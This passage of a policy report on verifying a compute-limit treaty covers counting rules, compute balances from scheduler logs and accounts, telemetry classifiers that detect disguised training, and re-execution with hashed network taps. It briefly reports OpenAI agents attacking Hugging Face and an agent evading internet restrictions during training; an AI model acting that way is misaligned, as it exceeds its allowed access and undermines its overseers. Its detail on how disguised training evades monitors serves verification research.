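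They identify one case where the rule fails, which is when training can be split into pieces that exchange almost no data. In the experiments they cite, researchers cut communication about 500-fold, but only on four servers of eight chips each, with models of up to a billion parameters. Nobody had shown that this works for the largest models. The rule could fail to detect such training, but the Commission's definition would still cover it. Under its guidelines, a developer that merges or averages several sets of weights must add up the compute behind all of them, however little the pieces communicated during training.

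Adding up everything an operator runs would be unfair to the operator. In the invented example, the declared run and the research row would total 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP even if the 900 experiments had nothing to do with the run. A reasonable compromise is to presume that large jobs belong together and let the operator separate them by showing that no weights, weight updates or private training data passed between them. The presumption should also cover jobs at other sites and companies, and that would require a shared register of saved models.

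### How a similar dispute ended in 1991

Countries have already disagreed about whether an arms control treaty still limits weapons that have been moved to another branch of the military. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which NATO and Warsaw Pact countries signed in November 1990, limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals. The Soviet Union had moved three army divisions to its naval infantry and coastal defense forces, and it argued that their equipment was exempt because the negotiators had agreed to leave naval forces out.

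The other countries replied that the treaty covered every tank on land in the region, whichever service owned it, unless the text specifically exempted it. The United States held up ratification over the issue. In June 1991 the Soviet Union made a binding commitment to offset the disputed equipment with equal cuts elsewhere, which gave the other countries the numbers they had bargained for without requiring Moscow to concede the legal argument.

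A compute treaty could follow the same drafting principle by covering all work that contributes to a model, whoever does it, except for listed exemptions. Offsets could also settle individual disputes. An operator that had moved its rollouts to a subsidiary could still deny that they were training, but deduct the compute they used from its next permitted run. The comparison is limited, though, because the disputed tanks still existed in 1991 and the Soviet Union could make up for them, whereas a model trained with too much compute remains just as capable after its developer accepts a smaller allowance.

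### Definitions that depend on purpose

The counting rules so far mostly depend on where weights and data go, but Dean and Larsen classify compute by what the work achieves. They define capabilities compute as compute with any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also makes models safer. The core examples are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and internal inference that supports any of these. Their definition covers the exploratory research that the Commission leaves out.

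They admit that this definition isn't crisp, but they think the exact line matters little as long as companies can't use compute labeled "non-capabilities" to advance capabilities substantially. An auditor still has to judge how much a project advances capabilities to know whether that condition holds. Dean and Larsen include misclassification among the abuses that worry them most, partly because it can happen without anyone intending to deceive. They want companies to state explicitly in their disclosures that they are not doing it.

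OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show how much can depend on the wording. In July, its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on "our latest models intended for deployment". The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer but continued smaller-scale training.

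An outsider cannot observe what a developer intends to do with a model, and the developer can change its mind. Paraphrases such as "deployment-focused training" are even looser. OpenAI's account of the attack traced the activity to one of several research models that were "not intended for public release". The August description of the pause, read literally, did not cover models of that kind. This doesn't mean that OpenAI kept training them. Immediately after the attack, it had also paused inference with its most advanced models in research clusters where runs could execute code or use tools with internet access, and then reviewed the workloads one by one.

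OpenAI's *Path to Astra* later described the pause more vaguely, as covering "certain frontier training (including certain training for Astra)". Astra was a model the company was preparing to release. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

In September an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The company then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause was defined by activities instead of intentions, but its wording was ambiguous. If "with tool-use" applied only to inference, all training stopped. If the phrase applied to the whole list, OpenAI could have continued pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from existing data without using tools.

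OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company said it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference of its frontier models 11 days after the pause began, in a statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. This does not settle whether pretraining had ever stopped.

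These pauses were voluntary, so OpenAI did not have to define them precisely. A treaty would need to identify the models and activities it covers and set a compute limit for whatever may continue. The Institute for Progress similarly criticizes the idea of "pacing" AI as vague, and wants governments to specify the risky research activities and their thresholds first.

### Publishing the work instead of judging its purpose

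The AI Futures Project offers a way to avoid some of these judgments. It suggests that AI companies spend at least 70% of their compute serving customers and 25% on safety research, and that they publish the results of that research and nearly all the code. Auditors would check that a company had published the work, rather than decide whether it was about safety. A company that used this share to improve its models' capabilities would pay the full cost and give its competitors the benefits.

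Publication could also make safety research less relevant, because researchers may avoid experimenting with a company's best models and code if they would have to reveal them. The AI Futures Project would therefore start by allowing about 5% of compute for this research, which would do little harm even if companies spent it all on capabilities, and adjust the rules before raising the share. Companies could withhold some code with prior approval, and researchers could ask auditors for further exceptions. Even so, the project assumes in its forecasts that the 25% would advance capabilities as much as an extra 5% of compute spent directly on them. It also considers a more conventional approach competitive with this one. Under that approach, auditors would confirm that the work is safety research and estimate how much the company's main models would gain from it.

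Publication is a useful supplement to a treaty's counting rules but a poor substitute for them, because a training run over the limit is still a violation even if the operator publishes everything about it. Publication reduces the incentive to mislabel research, but it also spreads whatever the research discovers. The AI Futures Project accepts that spread between countries and has recommended making all AI research public under a US-China agreement, partly because that would make verification easier. Governments that worry about other countries catching up may disagree. Publication is also a weaker deterrent to mislabeling when an operator has far more chips than its rivals, because they may not have enough chips to use what it publishes.

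At the invented site, publishing the code and results behind the 15% research claim would resolve much of the argument over what the experiments were for. The verifier would still have to establish that the experiments used 6.5 million chip-hours.

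## Draw up the compute balance from scheduler logs, bills and job records

Once both sides know what the operator had to declare and which work counts as training, the verifier can draw up a compute balance, a table that assigns a site's chip-hours over a given period to uses and lists any left over. The invented operator's reply already looks like one, with rows that add up to exactly 100%. Anyone can get that total by choosing the last row to fit, so the verifier has to rebuild the table from records, most of which the operator keeps.

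### Building the balance

Before looking at any jobs, the verifier lists each chip's serial number and the dates when it entered and left the site, then adds up the hours. At the invented site, all the chips were present throughout, which confirms the total of 43.2 million chip-hours. Broken chips and spares stay on the list, because otherwise the operator could retire a chip on paper and keep using it. As few as 650 chips missing from the list could take the declared run over the limit.

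If the operator rents its chips, the bill can be used to check this list. At a hypothetical price of $2 per chip-hour, the site would cost about $86 million for the period. If the operator had paid $100 million, it would have bought 50 million chip-hours, and the extra 6.8 million would be nearly enough for a run at the threshold.

Next, the verifier converts different types of chip to one unit. Dean and Larsen suggest H100-equivalents and want companies to publish their conversion ratios. Suppose 2,000 of the site's chips were a newer type with twice the H100's peak rate. They would count as 4,000 H100s, and the site's total would rise to 47.5 million H100-equivalent hours. The same chip might be only 1.4 times as fast as an H100 at generating text, which depends heavily on memory speed. An operator that could choose the ratio afterwards would pick whichever one made a job that was hard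 to explain look smaller. For a limit written in FLOP, both sides should therefore agree in advance to use the peak rate in one number format.

The verifier then assigns each chip-hour to exactly one use. The verifier usually starts with the scheduler log, where job-assigning software records who ran what, where and for how long. Adding up the log can count hours twice, because some jobs start before the period or end after it, and two jobs may share a chip. The log can also miss work that administrators started without the scheduler. For inference, one reservation may hold thousands of chips for weeks without any record of how busy they were.

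The balance should list idle chip time separately, with a reason such as repair or lack of work. If the operator labels whatever time is left over as idle, the balance will always add up, and an unlogged training run will look like idle time.

Finally, the verifier subtracts the assigned hours from the inventory and reports the remainder with its possible error. Suppose it trusts the chip count to within 1%, the inference hours to within 3% and the research hours to within 5%. Those margins are 0.43, 0.65 and 0.32 million chip-hours. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel out, and the combined error would be 0.84 million (the square root of the sum of their squares). But an operator hiding a run would push every error in the same direction. The verifier should therefore add the margins, which gives 1.4 million chip-hours, just enough to take the declared run to the limit.

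### What each kind of record shows

| Record | What it shows about purpose | Who could alter it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler log | Little beyond who started a job, where and for how long | The operator's system administrators | A cloud company's usage data, if the chips are rented; power readings |
| Billing records | That someone paid for a service | The operator's finance staff, or a customer it controls | The customer's accounts, bank and tax records |
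| Customer contracts | What the customer agreed to buy | The operator and customer together | Company ownership registers, interviews with the customer |
| Code and dataset references | What the job was set up to do | Engineers who can edit the stored files | Copies held elsewhere, re-running a sample |
| Staff records | Who worked on which project, and when | Managers and personnel staff | Payroll and tax records, private interviews |

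Scheduler logs are good evidence of when jobs ran but poor evidence of what they were for. Counters on the chips can be compared with the logs, but *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) points out that H100s have no built-in sealed logging. Anyone with privileged control of the host machine can reset, forge or suppress the counters. The same administrators could change both the log and the counters, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent records.

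Records at a cloud company are harder for the operator to change. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) note that cloud companies already hold billing information and basic technical data about how customers use their hardware, and think this is probably enough to develop ways of recognizing large-scale training and measuring its compute use. These records would not show what data a customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular evaluation, because checking either requires access to the customer's code and data.

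This outside record exists only if someone else owns the chips. Some AI companies run their own data centers, and Heim and colleagues say such a company should not be able to avoid scrutiny by classifying its use as internal. If the invented operator owns its site, the only bills for chip-hours may be transfers between its own departments. Customer payments would still help show that a service existed, but they would be less useful for measuring how much compute it used, since companies often charge for inference by the token and only the operator knows how many chip-hours each token took.

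A genuine contract can still mislead, because the operator could sell chip time to a subsidiary that pays its bills and uses the chips to train a model. The verifier therefore has to find out who ultimately owns each large customer. The American rule of 16 November 2026 on rented chips takes this approach for Chinese customers. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, it counts firms whose ultimate parents are Chinese and treats a data center that doesn't answer questions about its customers as potentially in violation. It requires a license once Chinese companies get access to more than about 760 H100s. That cutoff would be too high for the invented treaty, because 760 H100s provide 1.6 million chip-hours in 90 days, more than enough to push the declared run over the limit.

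Code and dataset references come closest to showing what a job was for, provided the files still exist and the job really used them. A reference only points to a file, and an engineer could replace that file.

Staff are useful sources partly because what they know is difficult to alter. Baker and colleagues think that interviews and whistleblower programs could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, for example by revealing conflicts between people's accounts. But the value of these methods depends on how many employees know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. The AI Futures Project suggests that whistleblower interviews and protections might be enough to verify a company's compute split if the government imposed harsh penalties. It would still prefer auditors with a privileged employee's access, who could check the split themselves. Software agents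 now start some jobs too, so fewer people may know what a job was for.

### Why names and project codes prove little

A job's name is usually whatever the person submitting it typed. A job called "eval-sweep" can update a model's weights, and the scheduler will still run it. Project codes exist mainly to charge work to budgets, so a team may use whichever code has money left. Even a label written honestly may be out of date, because it describes the plan when the job started.

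Seferis and Fist warn that an operator could split a project among several accounts or cloud companies. Each job record can then be accurate without showing the size of the whole project.

The verifier can learn more from the files each job reads and writes. An operator has no obvious reason to save a series of new weights from a job that only evaluates a model. If a dozen jobs with unrelated names use the same training data, and each starts from weights that the previous one saved, the verifier should count their combined compute as one training run. The operator could hide these links by copying or renaming the files, but would then have to explain where the weights came from.

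### Records made before the dispute

A record made before anyone questioned the site deserves more weight than one assembled in reply. When the hypothetical operator answers the verifier, it knows it must explain 87% of the chip-hours and that a run at the threshold needs 7.0 million of them, so it can choose categories and sizes to suit those figures. An employee filling in a log two months earlier would have had to guess what the verifier would ask in order to do the same.

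A record's value as evidence depends on when it was created, not when the operator handed it over. A bank statement handed over during the dispute is still good evidence if the bank recorded the payment when it was made. A spreadsheet of "research projects" written last week is weak evidence, though it is more credible if its dates and job sizes match older records held by someone else.

Operators could commit to their records in advance without revealing them. Each day, the operator would compute a cryptographic hash of its log, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and send only the hash to the verifier. If a dispute arose, the operator would disclose the log and the verifier would check that its hash matched the one sent earlier. This would expose later edits, but not information that was already false when the operator computed the hash.

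Logging systems also fail for innocent reasons, so a missing day of logs cannot automatically count as a violation. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that verification systems need testing to identify typical false alarms and their causes. It also proposes that the two sides agree beforehand on how to escalate disclosure and investigation until they can attribute a discrepancy to technical error or malice. For a compute balance, that could mean a trial period in which both sides learn how much compute usually goes unaccounted for when reporting is honest.

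### Dean and Larsen's log

Dean and Larsen designed their log for AI companies that want to prove how they divide their compute, but a treaty could use much of it. Every entry would include the GPU-hours, chip type and time window. Entries for work other than research and development (R&D) would also name the model. The remaining fields would depend on the type of work.

| Type of work | Person or account | Data | Transcript kept? | Marks whether it feeds into training? | Links to other work |
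|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R&D | Owner | Code and datasets | No | No | Jobs and agents it started, and any agent that started it |
| External inference | Customer's key or login | Tokens | Unless the customer has zero data retention | Yes | None |
| Internal inference | Internal key | Tokens | Unless under zero data retention | Yes | AI research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner | Tokens | Unless the input is under zero data retention | No | Work it monitored |

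The links make it harder to invent a single entry, because related entries have to agree. In Dean and Larsen's mock-up, one customer inference entry and an entry for a misuse-detection classifier both list 41 million tokens. If a company claimed far more customer traffic than its monitors had processed, an auditor could ask why.

The most valuable field for the counting rule proposed earlier records whether outputs feed into training. It identifies rollouts and synthetic data that would otherwise look like ordinary inference. But the company fills in this field and may not know the answer yet. It could mark a month of stored outputs "no" and later decide to train on them. It should then have to add a dated correction instead of overwriting the entry. An auditor could also work backwards from a training dataset, finding out which model generated its contents and checking how the company had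 marked that inference.

Under zero data retention, the company does not keep a customer's prompts and answers, so they are missing from the log. If a third of the invented site's inference fell under such arrangements, 7.2 million chip-hours would have no transcripts, which is slightly more than a run at the threshold would need.

The log would also need changes before it could enforce a limit on training. R&D entries do not name a model, so a treaty should require them to record which weights each job started from and which it saved. The log has no entry type for idle chips, and companies would estimate their share later. A treaty should instead require companies to record idle chips directly.

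### Anthropic's accounts

Financial accounts are another outside check, because companies can face penalties for misstating them. Dean and Larsen want companies to report on their compute first in their safety frameworks under SB 53, and then in financial disclosures or another channel with real liability.

Ordinary financial accounts can give a verifier a rough split of a company's compute spending. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* draws on Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. It reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, or at most 27% of the total. The outlet estimates that free access to Anthropic's Claude models cost up to another $640 million, and that training, research and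 internal use cost at least $5.93 billion, or 66%. A year earlier, serving made up at most 44% of $2.33 billion in spending.

Accountants classify a cost by what the company bought it for, but the verifier needs to know what the chips did, so these figures don't mean 27% inference and 66% training. Answering free users' questions is also inference, and including it could raise the customer share to 34%. The R&D category also includes Anthropic's own use of Claude, much of which is presumably inference. Tom's Hardware gives no separate figure for that use, so the total share of inference could be considerably higher.

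Dollars also convert poorly into chip-hours because prices vary. Anthropic says the short-term compute it buys when demand exceeds its capacity "typically carries a higher cost per unit". If the chips used for serving cost 50% more per hour than the others, 27% of the bill would buy only about 20% of the chip-hours. If the serving chips cost a third less, the same share of the bill would buy about 36%. Outsiders cannot make the conversion because Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD and doesn't give the percentage split.

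Anthropic's published expenses have no category for idle chips. The company recognizes the expense as compute becomes available to it, whether or not the chips are busy. According to Tom's Hardware, all of Anthropic's workloads draw on one pool of compute, and the company has not published its method for dividing the cost among them. Two accountants could therefore divide the cost of the same unused capacity differently and both produce defensible accounts.

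These figures are consistent with the invented operator's claim that it used 50% of its chip-hours for inference. Accounts like these are more useful for checking totals. They can show that a company paid for much more compute than it declared, or that it claimed a large inference business but had almost no revenue.

### How much a 6% error can hide

Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have much stronger reasons to manipulate it. Their diagram marks seven possible attacks, five around the logging and two later in the process. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure to manipulate the method.

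The 6% figure is an estimate for a proposed system, and Dean and Larsen say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal. One team could test the figure directly by hiding known jobs in a working cluster and seeing how many chip-hours an independent auditor missed. Baker and colleagues list this kind of adversarial testing among the work that verification still needs. Until someone does it, a verifier should treat 6% as a target and not assume that an ordinary audit has achieved it.

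Even if the 6% figure is right, its importance depends on the rule. Dean and Larsen model a slowdown with a 15% cap on compute. If 6% means six percentage points of a company's total, a company reporting 15% could be using 21%, or 40% more than the cap allows. That would weaken the slowdown but probably not defeat it. The same gap matters more under a training limit, because a single run within the unexplained compute can break the limit.

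At 40% utilization, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 7.0 million chip-hours, or 16% of the hypothetical site's total. An error of 6% of that total is 2.6 million chip-hours, enough for about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the same utilization. The table compares this site with one ten times larger over the same 90 days.

| | 20,000 H100s | 200,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Total capacity | 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
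| Compute that a 6% error could hide | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Share of the site needed for a run at the threshold | 16% | 1.6% |
| Share needed to take the declared run over the limit | 3.3% | 0.33% |

So a 6% error would be less than half the threshold, and even two errors of that size could not together hide a whole secret run at the invented site during this period. But one such error could hide almost twice the compute needed to take the declared run over the limit. At the larger site, it could hide three complete runs and most of a fourth.

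At about 54,000 H100s, the error becomes large enough to hide a whole run. Hidden compute also adds up over time. If the invented operator hid 6% of its chip-hours in every period and saved its progress, it could complete a run at the threshold in about eight months, even though each quarterly balance looked acceptable. The verifier therefore has to carry unexplained chip-hours forward each period. It should also allow for better utilization than the operator reported, since at 50% utilization the same error would hide 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

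The auditor should spend more effort on some errors than on others. The inference row is so large that a 3% mistake in it covers as many chip-hours as a 10% mistake in the research row. Under a training limit, confusing customer inference with misuse monitoring hardly matters, but chip-hours with no known use matter a great deal. The auditor should report these kinds of error separately, not as one combined percentage. Dean and Larsen would already require companies to publish an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve.

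A treaty could also set the permitted error as a fixed number of FLOP instead of a percentage. An allowance of 10²⁴ FLOP would be about 1.6% of the invented site's capacity for the period and 0.16% of the larger site's, so operators with more chips would have to keep proportionally more accurate records.

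## Check the balance against power and chip telemetry

The compute balance still depends largely on the operator's own records. The verifier can compare those records with telemetry, meaning physical measurements such as power, temperature and memory use taken while the hardware runs. Workload classification means inferring the kind of computation from these measurements, without access to any code or data, so a misleading job name doesn't affect it.

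### Why training leaves different traces

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) divides a training step into a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimizer update, which applies changes to the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass, so training on a token takes about three times as much energy as running the model on it. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) argues that an operator can move this energy use around but can't avoid it without giving up the weight updates.

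That is energy per token, but a power meter measures energy per second. A chip that answers many queries at once can be as heavily loaded as one that is training. Rahman and Tajdari ran models on an H100 in 286 configurations without training, and in 35% of them the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell within the range for training. A classifier therefore has to use how readings change over time.

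Much of that pattern comes from synchronization. In a large run, thousands of chips process different data and then exchange results so that every copy of the model gets the same update. Power is high while they calculate and drops while they exchange results. The high-power phase typically fills 55–80% of each cycle, according to *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) reports swings that repeat at intervals of one second to a few tens of seconds. *EasyRider* (2026) says that the power draw of big clusters may fall by 80–95% in a fraction of a second.

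Inference is less regular because requests arrive unpredictably and vary in length. Chips switch between reading prompts with heavy computation, generating answers at lower power, and waiting (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, *From Servers to Sites*, 2026). The total load may also fluctuate less because fewer servers may need to work in step, according to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026).

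Gargiulo and Kulp found that the optimizer update makes training especially easy to recognize. It is a brief quiet period in which the chip is probably mostly moving data rather than calculating. Rahman and Tajdari also look at how quickly memory fills at the start of a job and how closely power and memory use rise and fall together.

### Meters for the site, the rack and the chip

A site's total power shows its size but not its purpose. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 MW, so the invented site would draw about 20 MW. Cryptocurrency mines, factories and large hospital campuses can draw similar amounts.

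A faster meter can also pick up the training cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a data center that ran either a large training job or inference, alongside smaller jobs. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false alarm rate. The meter had to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

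The most effective disguise Kimpson and colleagues tried hid training in 73% of the five-minute recordings. Over a full day, their detection method still caught 87% of those runs, with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In a small experiment, a model trained with this disguise needed 93% more compute to reach the same result. But they simulated all the power readings because they had no measurements from a real multi-GPU facility, and they used their own model of inference.

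The invented site raises two further problems. The operator has already declared a training run there, so the verifier expects to find a training cycle. Also, the 650 chips that could push the declared run over the limit are about 3% of the site, whereas the large training job in the main simulation took 90% of the AI workload's peak power, and no test went below 20%.

Site power readings can also mislead for innocent reasons. Some non-training work, such as running a model over a large batch of stored documents, can have a regular power cycle like training's. A site could also show a flat load while training openly if it has equipment like that in *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI*, for which Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) built rack energy storage that smooths out training's power swings to protect the grid. The verifier would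 then need a meter between the storage and the chips.

Metering each rack or server lets inspectors compare the machines assigned to the declared run with the rest. If power use at racks listed under inference rises and falls in step with the declared run, the operator needs to explain why. Baker and colleagues suggest putting electricity meters on the units that distribute power to each server, mainly to count active chip-hours. They would add tamper-evident packaging and cameras, and note that inspectors may need to look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators. Separate devices could record the traffic between chips.

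The verifier can monitor a single chip by attaching its own probe or reading the chip's built-in counters. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on AI models it had not been trained on.

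They also made 680 recordings of disguised training, using four kinds of disguise that cut training speed by 28–69%. They tested the classifier on each kind after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of recordings for three of the kinds and 48–88% for the hardest, which an extra detection rule raised to at least 98%. The operator doesn't control the probe, but the invented site would need 20,000 probes to cover every chip, and nobody has shown that the results carry over to other hardware.

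### Rahman and Tajdari's experiment

Researchers were trying to identify computing jobs from physical measurements before anyone proposed using such measurements to verify an AI treaty. In *Catch Me If You Can* (2020), Copos and Peisert used power readings to identify activity on supercomputers. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), Tang and colleagues published data from a university cluster, including more than 17,000 GPU recordings labeled with 26 classes of neural network. That work assumed nobody was hiding anything. The MIT labels also identify the type of network but not whether it was training.

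Rahman and Tajdari set out to distinguish training from everything else, even when someone disguises it. Rahman works at MIRI, whose draft treaty would depend on this ability. The two researchers read nine counters once a second: processor utilization, memory utilization, memory used, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data sent and received over the link between the GPU and its server. Nvidia's standard management software provides these readings without slowing the job.

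The data came from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, three of them consumer products. Training accounted for 867 of the runs, 421 of which were disguised. Another 352 were inference, and the remaining 185 included scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle chips. Rahman and Tajdari summarized each 30-second window of readings as 166 statistics and used these statistics to train a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. They tested it on runs they had kept out of its training data.

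| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| All windows classified correctly | 98.2% |
| Training correctly identified (recall) | 98.9% |
| Other work wrongly flagged as training (false positives) | 3.06% |
| Disguises missing from the training data, average of 20 families | 92.2% |
| Hardest of those families | 42.6% |
| GPU model missing from the training data, eight others included | 99–100% |

The 98.2% figure is for new runs of mostly familiar work, though Gargiulo and Kulp mistakenly quote it as the average for unfamiliar disguises. In a harder test, Rahman and Tajdari left out one family of disguises at a time and checked whether the classifier could still detect it. Detection fell below 90% for five of the 20 families. The classifier did worst against people who had studied an earlier version of it, detecting 43–87% of their training. Once it had learned from examples of a disguise, it detected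 that disguise every time, but a verifier can't count on having examples of new ones.

Accuracy on unfamiliar hardware depended on which GPUs were in the training data. A classifier trained on one data center GPU was more than 90% accurate on other data center models, but one trained on a consumer GPU often fell below 50% on data center chips. A classifier trained on eight GPU models was almost perfectly accurate on the ninth. Many of the ninth model's workloads had probably also run on the other eight, so this result may say less about accuracy when both the chip and the workload are new. All nine were Nvidia products, and the results may not carry over to chips from Google, Amazon, AMD or Huawei.

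### Using the classifier at a large site

The largest tests used eight GPUs in a single server. The invented operator's declared run would occupy about 2,600 chips, 325 times as many, for the full 90 days. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several GPUs, and they expect larger runs to stay recognizable because such runs need so much communication between chips. That seems plausible, but the chips in a large cluster communicate through different equipment, and nobody has tested the classifier on such a cluster.

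The lack of realistic inference in Rahman and Tajdari's tests may matter more. They did not test a service that handles many users at once, which presumably would account for most of the invented site's inference, so their false positive rate may not apply to half the disputed chip-hours.

Even a 3.06% false-positive rate would produce many false flags. Suppose 650 of the 17,400 chips outside the declared run were secretly training. One 30-second reading from each of the 17,400 would correctly flag about 643 chips and wrongly flag about 510. Repeated readings would help if the errors were random, but not if the classifier got the same legitimate job wrong every time. The verifier should therefore first measure false positives on known work at the site, and treat a flag as a reason to investigate rather than proof of a violation.

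All these figures also assume that the counter readings are genuine, but an operator could forge them or replay old ones from permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari say a working system would need a tamper-resistant way to read the counters, a digital signature on the data sent to the verifier, and proof that nobody had altered the monitoring software. According to Kimpson and colleagues, the protected counters and firmware don't exist yet. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* explores timing and memory measurements as signs of GPU activity when the verifier trusts neither the chip nor its host machine.

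An external power meter can catch some false readings. Rahman and Tajdari connected a desktop computer to a smart plug and compared the plug's readings with the GPU's power counter over 49 workloads. In ordinary AI and scientific work, the whole computer drew 68–80 W more than the counter showed for the GPU. For some disguised runs, the gap was 180–230 W because the disguise made other parts of the computer work harder.

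### Accounting with analog sensors

Classification identifies the kind of work a chip did, but checking a limit in FLOP also requires knowing how much work it did. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to measure this with analog sensors, which are physical instruments separate from the chips. This is difficult because utilization can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, and no simple measurement reveals it.

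The simplest way is to count active chip-hours and compare them with the number that the declared work should have needed:

chip-hours accounted for = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × assumed utilization)

The verifier assumes high utilization so that the operator can't hide work by running more efficiently than expected. If it assumed 50% for the invented site, the declared run would account for 4.5 million chip-hours. An honest operator that achieved only 40% would have used 5.6 million and would appear to be hiding 1.1 million. Baker and colleagues suggest helping operators reach the assumed efficiency, although this would mean sharing technology with them.

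Another way is to convert measured power into an operation count. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute*, tested how well this would work on Nvidia A100 chips if the operator were trying to cheat. Energy per operation varied by a factor of about 25, mostly because of the number format. The same electricity bill can therefore cover very different amounts of computation. They express the limit on hidden work roughly like this:

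hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty in the declared work's energy + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

Hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. Even after confirming the declared number format, a verifier with only a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's peak capacity in that format. This figure is a theoretical ceiling, and it can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. In practice, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity without raising the measured energy above what honest work could have used.

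The ceiling falls to 0.059 if the verifier also re-runs the declared work, knows the chip's clock speed and assumes that any hidden work resembles one of two AI workloads the researchers measured. They say that no verifier can yet observe the clock speed reliably. Applied to the whole invented site, a ceiling of 0.059 would still allow about 9 × 10²⁴ hidden FLOP over the 90 days, almost a complete run at the threshold. That extrapolation is rough because the researchers tested single chips and have no version of the formula for a whole facility.

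Baker and colleagues' remaining option is to match each chip-hour to the physical pattern expected from the work declared for it. The verifier could learn those patterns by running the declared work on its own similar hardware. This is a more specific form of workload classification, because the verifier checks whether the chip did the declared job rather than whether it did any training. Baker and colleagues leave open whether an operator could imitate an expected pattern in fewer chip-hours.

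For the invented site, the best approach is to count active chip-hours with server meters and use patterns to check what the chips were doing in those hours. Converting power to FLOP is too imprecise to enforce the limit.

### Which explanations telemetry can contradict

| Operator's claim | Readings that would contradict it | What telemetry can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Declared training run | Many more chips working in step than declared, or for longer | The exact FLOP total |
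| Inference | Repeated weight updates | Whether outputs later became training data |
| Research | One large synchronized job instead of many small ones | What the experiments were for |
| Abandoned run | Training that continued after the stated end | Why it stopped and whether the weights survive |
| Idle chips | Sustained power well above the idle level | Why there was no work |
| Scientific computing | A training pattern | What the simulation was for |

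Telemetry is most useful when the operator denies training. The inference, idle and scientific rows make up 62% of the invented site's chip-hours, and sustained training in any of them would contradict the operator's account. In the other 38%, the operator admits to training or may have trained small models as experiments, so detecting training there would tell the verifier little without knowing how many chips worked together and for how long.

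Readings that fit a claim are weaker evidence than readings that contradict it, because the same computation can serve different purposes. Generating a training sample and answering a customer can both be forward passes through the same model on the same chips, so telemetry would not show that an operator was generating training samples on its inference servers.

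## Re-run a sample of the recorded work

Telemetry may show that a chip was running a finished model, but not which model it was, what input it received or what it produced. The verifier can check those details by re-execution, which means running a sample of the recorded work again and comparing the results. If the recorded model, prompt and answer are accurate, the verifier should be able to get the same answer by giving that model the same prompt.

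### From network traffic to a verdict

The method relies on hashes, the short file fingerprints that an operator could also use to protect its logs from later editing. By handing over a file's hash, an operator commits to that version and can't swap in another later. The file itself can stay secret, because nobody can work backwards to it from the hash.

A hashed log may still have been false when the operator wrote it. Network taps, which are devices that copy the data passing through a cable, avoid this problem by hashing the traffic itself. A detailed plan for using them comes from Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI. It has six steps:

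1. A tap hashes small groups of data packets as they enter or leave a group of chips, and sends only the hashes to the verifier. Both sides note when each hash arrives, which dates the record.
2. The operator gets a copy of the hashes through a split optical fiber and checks that the tap sent nothing else. It keeps the original data and lists which hashes belong to which job.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. By then the operator has committed to all of them, so it can't tidy up the ones it has to defend.
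4. The operator loads the original data for those hashes into a sealed-off set of computers in its own building, along with the details needed to repeat the work.
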